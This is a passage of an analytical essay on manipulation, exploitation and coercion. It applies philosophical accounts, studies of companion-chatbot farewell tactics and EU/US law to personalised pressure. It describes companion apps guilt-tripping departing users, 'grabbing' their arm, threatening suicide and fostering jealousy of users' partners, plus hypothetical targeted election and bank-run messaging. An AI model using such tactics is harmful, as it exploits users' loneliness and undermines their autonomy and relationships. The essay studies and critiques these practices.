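A case Cohen calls Shrewd Beggar comes closer to personalised persuasion. A beggar follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money. The father's hand is already in his pocket, his children are watching, and he wants to set them an example. He gives, although he would have walked past the beggar in the street a minute earlier. Cohen considers this manipulation, yet the father acted on his own values and did nothing he would call a mistake. A charity with access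 to people's card payments could do the same to thousands of customers at once.

It is harder to say whether the father has a complaint. He might laugh when he found out, or feel that the beggar had used his children against him. On Rudinow's view he probably wasn't manipulated, because wanting to set a good example is hardly a weakness. The beggar's timing encourages the father to act on his values, but the gambler has already decided, when calm, that she doesn't want to play, so the casino's timing works against hers.

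Cohen also thinks people can be right to give way to pressure even when they can't justify doing so on the merits, because being swayable at the right moments is a healthy part of social life. A person who never let friends talk her into anything would get on badly with others and miss much that they could see and she couldn't. This argument counts against any simple rule that responding more strongly than an incentive deserves is a mistake, but it is a much weaker defence of a company that profits from the response.

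The account also has to explain why manipulation is wrong. Noggle thinks it is always presumptively immoral because it gets people to make mistakes, and mistakes are bad. The worst manipulation also damages people's well-being and autonomy. But people often feel violated when they discover that someone has manipulated them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia remarks, and we don't usually feel violated by our own mistakes.

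### Operating a person

In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), Cohen concludes from these counterexamples that manipulation has no definition. He argues that argument is too entangled with other kinds of influence for us to identify manipulation by the absence of argument. A friend who makes a good case also has a tone of voice, picks her moment and knows what we like to hear. As such features accumulate, we begin to see the influence as manipulation. He says we then see one person as operating another like a machine, a metaphor he calls "mechanification".

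Manipulation is then a cluster concept, which means that it has a set of typical features, none of them necessary. The more of them an influence has, the closer it is to a standard case. In *Manipulation: The Anatomy* (2025), Cohen gives ten:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
- how intense that intention is
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
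- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influencer acts for his own sake
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- how little people would expect such influence in the circumstances

The last of these explains why a used-car salesman can get away with flattery that would be alarming from a surgeon.

Cohen would therefore see the sceptical commenter's talk of points and pressure as a good reason to use the word "manipulation", because that talk describes a person as if they were a device with buttons.

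Cohen separates manipulation from plain lying on similar grounds. In his example, a man in a bad mood is waiting at a crossing when a passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market. The man knows that it does, but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He has lied, but he didn't need to understand the passer-by's mind, and he has no plan for the passer-by beyond wanting him to go away. Cohen doesn't think this is manipulation, though it is on Rudinow's definition if the man meant to influence what the passer-by did.

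The obvious drawback of the cluster view is that it gives no clear boundary. Two people could agree on every fact about a message and still disagree about whether it manipulates, because one thinks it treats its target like a machine to be operated and the other thinks it is good salesmanship. Cohen accepts that there is no sharp line, but denies that manipulation is typically bad, since we use it all the time to calm one another's insecurities and get through awkward conversations. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), he also rejects the claim that it is always disrespectful. Someone complaining about an advertisement therefore has to say which of the ten features she objects to. This may be an advantage, because "it used my loneliness to sell me credit" is a clearer complaint than "it manipulated me".

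### Threats, offers and exploitation

A threat works on a person's pain points, or what she fears, and an offer works on her pleasure points, or what she wants. The wording of a proposal doesn't always show which it is. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, Robert Nozick distinguishes the two by comparing the proposal with the normal and expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would have been, and an offer if it makes the consequences of accepting better.

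In one of Nozick's examples, a drug dealer who regularly sells to an addict says that today he will sell only if the addict beats somebody up. The addict expected to buy his drugs as usual, so this is a threat to withhold them. From a stranger, the same proposal would be an offer. "Expected" can also mean morally expected. A slave-owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip one beating if the slave does some task is making a threat, because he shouldn't be beating the slave at all.

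An online service that contacts someone daily can change what she expects. Suppose a casino gives a customer free credit every Friday for a year, then tells her she will get it this Friday only if she deposits money before midnight. The first few credits were offers, but she now counts on the credit, so the casino is threatening to withhold it, though the loss is far too small to amount to coercion.

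Exploitation is different again. In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer describes it as taking unfair advantage of someone, and argues that it can benefit both sides and have the victim's full consent. A tow-truck driver who finds a motorist stuck in a snowstorm and charges ten times the usual price may exploit her, even though she is glad to pay and ends up better off. Wertheimer considers a fair price to be roughly what she would have paid in a competitive market. The driver hasn't manipulated her, because she understands her situation and makes the best choice available.

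Allen Wood uses "exploitation" more widely, to mean using someone's vulnerability for one's own ends, whether or not the terms are unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Wood prefers to define "coercion", "manipulation" and "exploitation" without a moral verdict, so that we can cite facts about a situation as reasons for condemning it. If a casino targets a distressed gambler with the same odds and bonus it gives everybody else, the price is no evidence of unfairness, but the casino is still using her distress. A defender of Wertheimer's definition could reply that an advantage can be unfair because of how one party obtained the agreement.

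People can also manipulate without exploiting anyone in either sense. A daughter who nags her father until he sees a doctor about his cough gains nothing from it, and he may well be grateful.

### One gambler, six messages

Suppose that Anna's online history shows that she gambles late at night after quarrels. When she is calm she thinks this is a bad habit and wants to stop. Six different messages might reach her:

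1. Her bank tells her, accurately, that she has lost £400 on nights like this one since the spring.
2. A casino offers all its customers 10 per cent extra credit on Monday at noon.
3. The casino sends Anna a free bet at one in the morning, an hour after a quarrel.
4. She tells a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner, that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be miserable without her and begs her to stay.
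5. The casino's chat host tells her that her friends disapprove of her and are tired of hearing from her, which is false, so that she will keep playing instead of ringing them.
6. Someone who has seen her betting history threatens to send it to her employer unless she pays.

None of the philosophers discusses Anna, so the table applies their definitions to her.

| Message | Pressure accounts | Rudinow's condition | Mistake Account | Cluster view |
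|---|---|---|---|---|
| True warning | Not manipulation, if the bank means to convince her | Not manipulation | Not manipulation; it helps her avoid a mistake | Few of the features |
| General discount | Slight pressure at most | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, unless it relies on weak will | Few of the features; people expect discounts |
| Timed free bet | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation, if she plays against her own judgement | Very close to a standard case |
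| Pleading chatbot | Manipulation | Manipulation, if it works through her loneliness | Manipulation, if she stays against her judgement or from misplaced guilt | Many of the features, but intention is doubtful |
| False claim about friends | Manipulation, through the felt cost of their disapproval | Manipulation, by deception | Manipulation, by a false belief | Many of the features |
| Threat to expose her | Coercion, if serious enough | Coercion, though aimed at a weak point | Coercion, if paying is her least bad option | Closer to coercion |

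On all the accounts, the bank's true warning doesn't manipulate her, even though the bank uses the same history as everyone else and may send the message at the same hour as the casino. The bank wants her to see what she tends to lose, and she would endorse the warning the next morning. But if the bank showed her pictures of bankrupt families to make her more afraid than a £400 loss warrants, that would be manipulation on the trickery accounts, even if the bank meant well.

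The accounts also agree that the free bet at one in the morning is manipulative, though on the Mistake Account this holds only if Anna acts against her own judgement. The bet is an offer rather than a threat, because she is no worse off if she ignores it, and everything the casino tells her may be true. It is manipulative because the casino chose the hour when she would be least able to act on her own decision to stop. This exploits her in Wood's sense even if the bet is generous.

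The false claim about Anna's friends is manipulation on every account, but for different reasons. For Rudinow and Noggle, the falsehood is enough. Cohen would require more, and the claim qualifies because it plays on Anna's fear of rejection and is part of the casino's plan to keep her at the table. The lie may also create the weakness it relies on, because if Anna believes that her friends are tired of her, she is likely to have more bad nights, and so more hours when a free bet will work.

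Whether the threat to expose her is coercion or manipulation depends on how bad exposure would be. If she would lose her job, she has no reasonable alternative to paying, and this is coercion. It makes no difference that the blackmailer found the material for the threat in her profile. If her employer already knows and doesn't care, the threat is empty and could work only by making her panic. Noggle could then identify a mistake in her response, and the case would look more like manipulation.

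The casino's general Monday discount is less harmless than the discount on the coat. Many people gamble against their better judgement, and if the casino's profits from the offer come mainly from them, the offer may rely on weakness of will even though it isn't aimed at anyone in particular. That would matter on the Mistake Account, but Rudinow's condition would apply only if the casino had that weakness in mind.

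The chatbot is the hardest of the six. Its message looks like ordinary emotional blackmail, and if a human friend sent it every night we would probably call him manipulative. But guilt about a friend's loneliness is often appropriate, and guilt about leaving a program alone probably isn't, so the chatbot's plea seems more likely than the friend's to produce a faulty emotion. It is less clear whether anyone is playing on a supposed weakness. The company may have written the plea with lonely users in mind, or the program may have produced it because similar replies kept earlier users talking, in which case nobody at the company needed to suppose anything about Anna.

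## What the word "social" adds

The chatbot that begs Anna not to go to bed interacts only with Anna, but the weakness it exploits is loneliness, or a sense of duty towards a friend, and both are hard to describe without mentioning other people. That is a reason to call its plea social manipulation. The sceptical commenter in the 2014 reading group would presumably have disagreed, on the grounds that the program only finds a weakness and exploits it.

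Manipulation can be social in its means, when it works through trust, friendship, shame, status or the opinion of peers, as when a double-glazing salesman mentions that the whole street has signed up. It can be social in the skill it takes, when the manipulator has to work out what others believe and want, as a con man does when he decides which story a particular widow will believe. And it can be social in its target, when the aim is to change a group, an institution or an alliance rather than one person. These often go together, but the salesman may use social means without social skill if he has learnt his line by heart and has no idea why it works. Bostrom's use of "social manipulation" covers both skill and target, since it includes modelling people's minds and persuading whole states.

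Philosophers also use "social" more broadly. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) treats "social influence" as a category that includes deception, coercion and manipulation. In this sense, even a passenger who warns a driver about an obstacle influences him socially. The commenter can't have meant this, because then every kind of manipulation would be social and the objection would make no sense.

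### The argument, premise by premise

The commenter didn't spell out an argument, but the description of the machine suggests one:

1. The system finds out what one person fears and enjoys.
2. It moves her by applying the right amount of pressure to those fears and pleasures.
3. Neither step depends on relations between people.
4. Manipulation is social only if it depends on relations between people.
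5. So the system is not engaged in social manipulation.

The first two premises just describe the machine, and the fourth is close to a definition. The argument rests mostly on the third, and whether that premise is true depends on what we mean by "social".

If "social" describes the means of manipulation, it fits some pressure points and not others. An open box of chocolates would tempt even a dieter with no friends. But the casino host's lie about Anna's friends works only because she has friends and cares what they think of her. The desire for approval and belonging and the fear of rejection are social in the same way, and they are among the first things anyone would look for in someone's posts and messages.

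To exploit a person's fear of rejection, a system needs somebody who might reject her, or a convincing imitation, such as the program that pleads with Anna. The commenter could reply that this fear is still a fact about one person, much like a fear of heights, which can be exploited with a height or a picture of one. On this view, the system finds the fear in her data and uses it, and it makes no difference that the fear is about people. The reply is partly right, because nobody else has to take part, but the system then has to imitate somebody.

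If "social" refers to the skill, the description leaves the question open, because a system might reason about what Anna believes or might try different messages and keep the ones that work. The third premise looks safest if "social" refers to the target, because the machine targets one person at a time.

### How companion chatbots respond to a goodbye

Companion chatbots are a good place to look for social means, because their users often treat them as people. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that nearly a quarter of the users of three companion apps said goodbye before closing the app, though they didn't need to, and that farewells were more common after longer conversations. When a user says goodbye, the company learns that they are about to leave, and the chatbot can still reply before they do.

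The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, 1,200 in all. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply. Two of the researchers read the replies, drew up a list of six manipulative tactics and sorted the replies by hand, with almost perfect agreement.

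On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the answers used at least one of the tactics. The share was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. On the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, it was zero, so companies can evidently build a companion that doesn't use these tactics. In an example from *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for such chatbots, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also respects, throughout the dialogue, a user's wish to leave.

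De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies copied from the apps. An "End Conversation" button appeared, and people could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes.

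| Jessie's reply | Tactic | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | None | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Has one more thing to say before the user goes | Fear of missing out | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | Restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | Pressure to respond | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
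| Protests that they were just getting to know each other | Premature exit | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says that it exists solely for the user and needs them | Emotional neglect | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Not tested | Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies used two tactics. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that all six tactics kept people longer, but the experiment tested only five.

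All five tactics kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye. The researchers say the tactics raised engagement by up to 14 times, but the absolute increase was small, from roughly one message for every four people to between three and four messages per person. Even the most effective reply kept people for less than a minute and a half longer.

The comparison also has a weakness, because Jessie's ordinary goodbye closes the conversation while nearly all the manipulative replies invite an answer. A friendly question about the user's plans for the evening might also have kept people for a while, but no group received one, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from manipulation and how much from leaving the conversation open. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have been in a hurry to leave.

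The most effective reply kept people in the conversation by making them curious, according to their own ratings. This is barely social, because a television series can hold people in the same way with a cliffhanger. Anger led people to write more after all five replies but didn't make them stay longer. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. The plea that relied most openly on the user's concern for the chatbot, "I exist solely for you", kept people for the shortest time of the five.

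Social norms did affect how people replied. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back, 50 for each tactic. About three quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent answered politely. When the chatbot had pleaded that it needed them, more than half were polite. One person assured it that it had been "more than enough". Another, whose arm it had "grabbed", offered to come back after eight that evening. Others were less patient, and one wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". People who are too polite to leave a program without replying are responding to social pressure, even if they don't feel guilty about leaving.

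In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the researchers retested the most effective reply and found a similar effect whether people had chatted for five minutes or fifteen. The reply again raised curiosity but not enjoyment. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and said what they thought of it. The clingy and forceful replies made them much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it, but the promise of one more thing to say did neither.

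Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, quotes De Freitas as saying that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. That seems a little strong, because readers in the last experiment rated the reply as more manipulative than a neutral one, though they didn't hold it against the company. In the announcement of a 2026 talk on the research, De Freitas adds that people who sense an intention to manipulate are less easily drawn in by curiosity, so noticing the tactic may give some protection.

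### Longer relationships

Fifteen minutes with Jessie may be too short for anyone to feel guilty about leaving her, but people who have used a companion for months do describe guilt. In *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, a man called John says he feels guilty when he falls asleep early and hasn't told his companion about his day. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that Replika users have written about feeling guilt and shame for "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account.

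Later research has studied such relationships directly instead of repeating the experiment. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman said goodbye before deleting her app, and the reply made her doubt the decision. Another tried to break up with a possessive companion, which answered that it would kill itself if she left. The companion was playing a character from a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may partly have been role-play, but it still frightened her.

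We can't tell from sixteen people how common any of this is, especially since the researchers sought out people who had posted about their relationships. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined a larger set of chat logs and found that a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This fits the pattern but doesn't prove it. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

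Companies can also try to keep users from leaving with no pretence of friendship. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five companion apps and found that all of them had interface designs that served the company at the user's expense. One app, HiWaifu, shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters each time a user closes a chat. The pop-up seems to have the same aim as Jessie's pleas, but it works like a product recommendation on any website.

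### Social pressure without social understanding

Jessie replied to the goodbye with a fixed sentence. Everyone in a group received the same one, whatever they had said in the previous 15 minutes, so the program needed no profile of the user and no estimate of what they believed or wanted. GPT-4 wrote the rest of the conversation and may have adapted to each person, but the reply to the goodbye used social means without requiring any social skill.

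The Tamagotchi, released in 1996, is a much simpler and better example. It was an egg-shaped toy with a creature on its screen that died if its owner neglected it. Karpas recalls that adults as well as children knew it had no feelings and looked after it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle says that such objects push our "evolutionary buttons", because we respond to anything that seems to need our care. Michal Luria, who studies how people relate to computers, says that hardly any chatbot users think they are talking to a person, but that knowing they aren't doesn't change how they respond.

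A system can exploit a social pressure point without representing it as social. Suppose a shopping app tests thousands of notifications on a teenager, and she opens those that contain a classmate's name because she is afraid of being left out. The app stores only that certain words make her more likely to tap, and represents neither the classmate nor the fear.

A system may predict her behaviour this well without understanding her fear. The difference shows mainly in new situations. If she falls out with the classmate, a system that understood friendship would predict that the name would upset her and would choose another. The app would keep sending the same name until she stopped tapping. Experiments on theory of mind therefore change the details of a story to test whether a system can still follow what people believe.

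It isn't clear how much understanding lies behind the companion apps' replies. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the replies come from training that rewards long conversations, from developers' instructions, or from something nobody planned. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion AI, advises treating risks inferred only from a company's incentives as hypotheses to test. It may make little difference to the user whether the system understands her, since a teenager can feel just as miserable about being left out when it doesn't.

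### From one person to many

The commenter's argument is most convincing about the target of manipulation, since a machine that works on one person's fears seems to leave groups and institutions alone. But it could do this to many people. Suppose a candidate is going to win an election by 900 votes, and a system sends private messages to 100,000 of her supporters. If 451 of them, about one in 220, switch to her opponent, she loses. The system can persuade each of them through a different worry, and none of them needs to know about the others.

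The result is social in that a whole town gets a different mayor, but one can reply that adding up effects on individuals is not the same as steering relations between them. In the election, each voter's change of mind can be independent of everyone else's. The messages could go out in any order, and half as many would change about half as many votes. The winner changes suddenly at the 451st switch because of the voting rule, not because of anything that happens between the voters.

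A system could privately send each of a bank's depositors a false rumour that the bank is about to fail, just as it sent the political messages. Each person who withdraws money would give the others a reason to do the same, and the withdrawals could make the rumour true within hours. Whether the manipulation is social therefore depends on whether people's responses to the messages affect one another, not on whether the messages are private.

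Building a coalition depends on relations in the same way. Suppose two members of a committee would each support a merger if the other did, but neither wants to go first. A manipulator tells each of them that the other has already agreed. Both statements are false when he makes them, but they soon become true. He could not have done this with either member alone, and he had to know that each was waiting for the other.

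Turning allies against each other looks more like the commenter's machine. Two shareholders can block a sale as long as they vote together, so someone who wants the sale sends each of them an unkind remark that the other really made in an old email. The target is social because the sender chose these two people for the tie between them, and the plan succeeds only if that tie breaks, even though each message on its own might seem to press only on one person's hurt pride.

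In practice the two kinds of influence mix, because voters who change their minds talk to their neighbours. *Manipulation and the Affective Realm of Social Media* (Fischer, 2022) describes a campaign that used both. It defines manipulation as influence that makes an end seem more pleasant or unpleasant, which draws people towards it or away from it but leaves them free to choose. This is close to the commenter's pain and pleasure points. Yet the paper's main example is "Stop the Steal", in which Donald Trump and his allies claimed that Democrats had stolen the 2020 American presidential election.

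On Fischer's account, the campaign stirred up anger, fear and mistrust of the electoral system, and presented Trump as the man who could put things right. Emails asking for money could work on people one at a time, but the Facebook group, the hashtag and the many likes and shares worked partly by showing supporters how many others felt the same. Fischer also thinks the campaign set out to undermine an essential democratic process, so its target was more than a collection of individuals. His chapter is a case analysis, and he doesn't measure how many people the campaign moved or how many were already angry.

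Adding up individual effects is no less serious, since two votes can decide an election, but the two methods require different things of a system. To change 451 separate votes, it needs many recipients and a small effect on each, and it can find out what works by counting results. To break up an alliance, it needs to know who relies on whom and to predict how one person will react to what another does. It may get only one attempt, because shareholders who discover the trick will compare their emails. The experiments with Jessie provide little evidence about either method, since a technique that keeps someone chatting for another minute may not change a vote.

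A system that targets only one user can still affect the people around her. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had a boyfriend as well as an AI companion. The companion's messages were so jealous that she began calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" when she talked to it. When she visited his city, it sent notifications asking why she was with someone else and telling her that it "could be better". When another woman's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how much the concert meant to her, but that it would always be by her side. If such messages keep people talking, a system could learn to weaken a user's other relationships even if its designers measured only the time she spent on the app.

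## How the law separates manipulation from the exploitation of vulnerabilities

European law has separate rules for tricking people and for taking advantage of a weakness they already have. The sceptical commenter of 2014 drew a similar line between manipulating someone and pressing on their pain and pleasure points. The legal distinction is clearest in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Article 5 bans certain AI practices outright. Its first two bans deal with manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and have applied since 2 February 2025.

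### The two bans in the AI Act

| | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system uses | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | A vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion of behaviour | Material, through an appreciably weaker ability to make an informed decision | Material |
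| Changed decision | The person decides something they would not otherwise have decided | Not a separate condition |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | To the person, someone else or a group | To the person or someone else |

A system breaks a ban only if it meets every condition in the column, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

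Only the first ban requires a technique. The Act doesn't define "manipulative", but recital 29 in its preamble describes techniques that people are unaware of, and also ones they are aware of but can't control or resist. The recital therefore seems to cover the lender who tells the man in debt exactly what the countdown clock is for. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as aimed at influence that the person doesn't notice, which would exclude that lender.

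The word "purposefully" is harder to apply. If a companion app learnt by trial and error to plead with departing users, nobody at the company may have chosen those pleas. The Future of Privacy Forum says the ban applies even when there is no intention to manipulate. The wording partly supports this, since the system need only have the effect of distorting behaviour. But "purposefully" describes the technique, not the effect. A court could take it to refer to the technique's function, much as Klenk defines an influence's aim, or could require that somebody intended to manipulate.

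The condition on informed decisions is probably the most important difference for pressure points. Anna, the late-night gambler, may know the odds, why the casino has written to her and that she will regret playing, so in one sense she is well informed. Under (a), her lawyer would have to argue that the ability to make an informed decision includes the ability to act on what one knows. Under (b), the lawyer could skip that argument but would have to show that Anna's weakness has one of the listed causes.

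Both bans require significant harm. Recital 29 mentions harm to physical and psychological health and to financial interests, and allows for harm that builds up over time. Keeping people a little longer, as Jessie did, would not count as significant harm, but a companion that spends months turning a user against her boyfriend and parents might well cause it. Because (a) also counts harm to groups, it could cover the false rumour that starts a bank run.

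The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude lawful persuasion from both Article 5 bans, along with any AI system that is manipulative, deceptive or exploitative but not likely to cause significant harm. Recital 29 adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

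The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Loneliness, grief and debt

If a company's profiling shows that a man is lonely, his loneliness by itself probably falls outside (b). Loneliness is neither an age nor a disability, and it probably isn't a "social situation" either. Recital 29's examples are people living in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities, so the phrase seems to mean someone's position in society, and people in any position can be lonely.

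Grief is similar, though it often accompanies a vulnerability that is on the list. A widow of 84 may be vulnerable because of her age, and a young widower who has lost half the household's income may be in a specific economic situation. Grief that becomes a lasting depression may count as a disability, as might a gambling disorder if Anna has one. The man in debt has a better claim, since debt is plainly economic. But a few missed payments may not be enough, since the recital's example is extreme poverty.

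*Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, says that companies sort people into categories such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior". Both fit the grounds in (b) fairly well. A label such as "gambles after quarrels" doesn't, though it would be far more useful to a casino. The list in (b) covers characteristics that whole groups share, but companies build profiles to find what is particular to one person, so the most personal pressure points are the most likely to fall outside the list.

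Some of these cases fall under (a) instead. Suppose a firm sells conversations with a chatbot that poses as the spirit of a dead relative, and finds customers through their searches for funeral flowers. The chatbot tells a widower that his wife is unhappy and needs him to come back tomorrow, and he spends his savings. The technique is deceptive, he would not have paid if he had understood what he was talking to, and the harm is significant.

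A travel company might notice that he buys things at three in the morning, when he can't sleep. If it sends him an accurate cruise offer at that hour, he might book a trip that he can afford but doesn't want. Even if the timing counts as a manipulative technique, one unwanted cruise is probably not significant harm, so neither ban would apply. Sending the offer then would still be manipulation under several of the philosophical accounts.

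### Pressure in consumer law

The widower could still complain under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers what businesses do to consumers, with or without AI. It separates misleading practices from aggressive ones. Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and is likely to lead them to a purchase or other decision they would not otherwise have made.

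Article 2 defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without force or threats, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Arguing that a practice was only pressure is therefore a poor defence.

The phrase "position of power" fits a builder who has already taken off a customer's roof and now wants more money. It fits a casino less obviously if the casino merely knows what time of day Anna tends to say yes, because she could close the app. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, however, using information about consumers' vulnerabilities can amount to undue influence, which suggests that knowledge can be a form of power.

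Under Article 9, one factor in deciding whether a practice is aggressive is whether the trader knowingly exploited a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Bereavement fits this much better than it fits the AI Act's list, though ordinary loneliness may not be grave enough. The Directive also does not require significant harm, so the unwanted cruise could count.

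It is easy to prove that the travel company was aware of a customer's vulnerability if it has a file marked "recently widowed", but much harder if a program has learnt only that the customer buys more at three in the morning, with no record of why. The AI Act deals better with such a program because it covers effects as well as objectives.

The Directive's usual standard, the average consumer, is also a problem. Authorities can use the average member of a vulnerable group instead, but the Directive describes such groups by infirmity, age or credulity. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that online vulnerability depends on the situation, since tiredness, distress, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. If she is right, the same consumer may need different protection at different times.

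### Platforms and sensitive data

The Digital Services Act of 2022 adds rules for online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 25 forbids them from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It requires no proof of harm, but it leaves out practices that the consumer directive or data protection law already covers. It also doesn't apply to an ordinary shop or casino. A companion chatbot that talks privately to one user is probably not a platform either.

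The rules on advertising instead restrict the use of data. Article 26 bars platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Article 28 bars advertising based on profiling when the platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. Neither article requires proof that a particular advertisement was manipulative, so even an honest advertisement for a diabetes clinic is unlawful if the platform used health data to choose who saw it.

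A ban on using certain data is easier to apply than a ban on manipulation, but it covers pressure points only partly. The label "eating disorder" is health data. A record of late nights, quarrels and small bets may not be, though the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that reveal something sensitive only indirectly can still fall into a special category. Lawyers could therefore argue that data pointing to a gambling disorder are health data, but this would be much harder to argue about data showing only that Anna has had a bad evening.

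The Commission has begun to enforce the Act. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, in part because its blue tick, which anyone could buy, misled users about whether an account was genuine. In July 2026 it provisionally found that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break the Act, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. These cases concern the general design of a service, and a case about a message written for one person's weakness would need different evidence, because an investigator can't find such a message by opening the app.

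### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the rules on harassment, coercion and undue influence. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the text article by article, and four of the changes bear on personal pressure points:

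- Article 5 would extend the definition of vulnerable consumers to people affected by a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair their judgement.
- Article 10 would forbid every trader with an online interface, and not just platforms, to design it in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. An annex lists designs that are always unfair.
- Article 12 would extend the advertising bans on sensitive data and minors beyond platforms.
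- Article 13 would forbid personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

Article 12 contains no general ban on advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The Commission's earlier review of consumer law had identified the problem, and Mondaq's *European Commission Consults On Digital Fairness Act* lists the review's examples as advertising that exploits personal problems, financial difficulties or negative mental states. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included such a ban. Earlier in the year, the DSA Observatory (2026) had asked for an explicit statement that exploiting digital vulnerability breaches the professional care that traders owe consumers.

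Article 13 might not stop the casino's free bet. A free bet is a price cut, and William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026), a law firm's summary, says beneficial personalisation such as a student discount would remain lawful. For the article to apply, the casino would also have to know that Anna is vulnerable, and the proposal doesn't oblige it to process extra data to find out. Her better argument would be that the bet is undue influence, which is already unlawful.

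Article 17, on features that encourage compulsive use, is the relevant provision for companion apps. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that the features users must be able to switch off include simulated relationships that encourage people to stay. The Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it was concerned about disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies deliberately design and test. An off switch does seem a weak remedy for a plea that works because the user feels responsible for the companion, since she has to decide in advance to silence something she is fond of.

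None of this was law in early December 2026. The European Parliament and the member states still had to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it entered into force. A companion proposal would let the Commission investigate the largest cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

### The United States

American federal law has no general ban on manipulation or on exploiting vulnerabilities. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

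The FTC has used these powers against manipulative design, or "dark patterns". In 2022 Epic Games, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million over button layouts that led players to buy things by accident. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it had signed people up for its Prime service without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

In these cases, people paid for things they had not meant to buy, whereas Anna means to place her bet when she places it. Nothing the casino says is false, so she would have to rely on unfairness, and the casino would reply that she could have avoided the loss by ignoring the message. Whether she could "reasonably" have ignored it at one in the morning is much the same question Rudinow raised about weaknesses that leave a person unable to resist.

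### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

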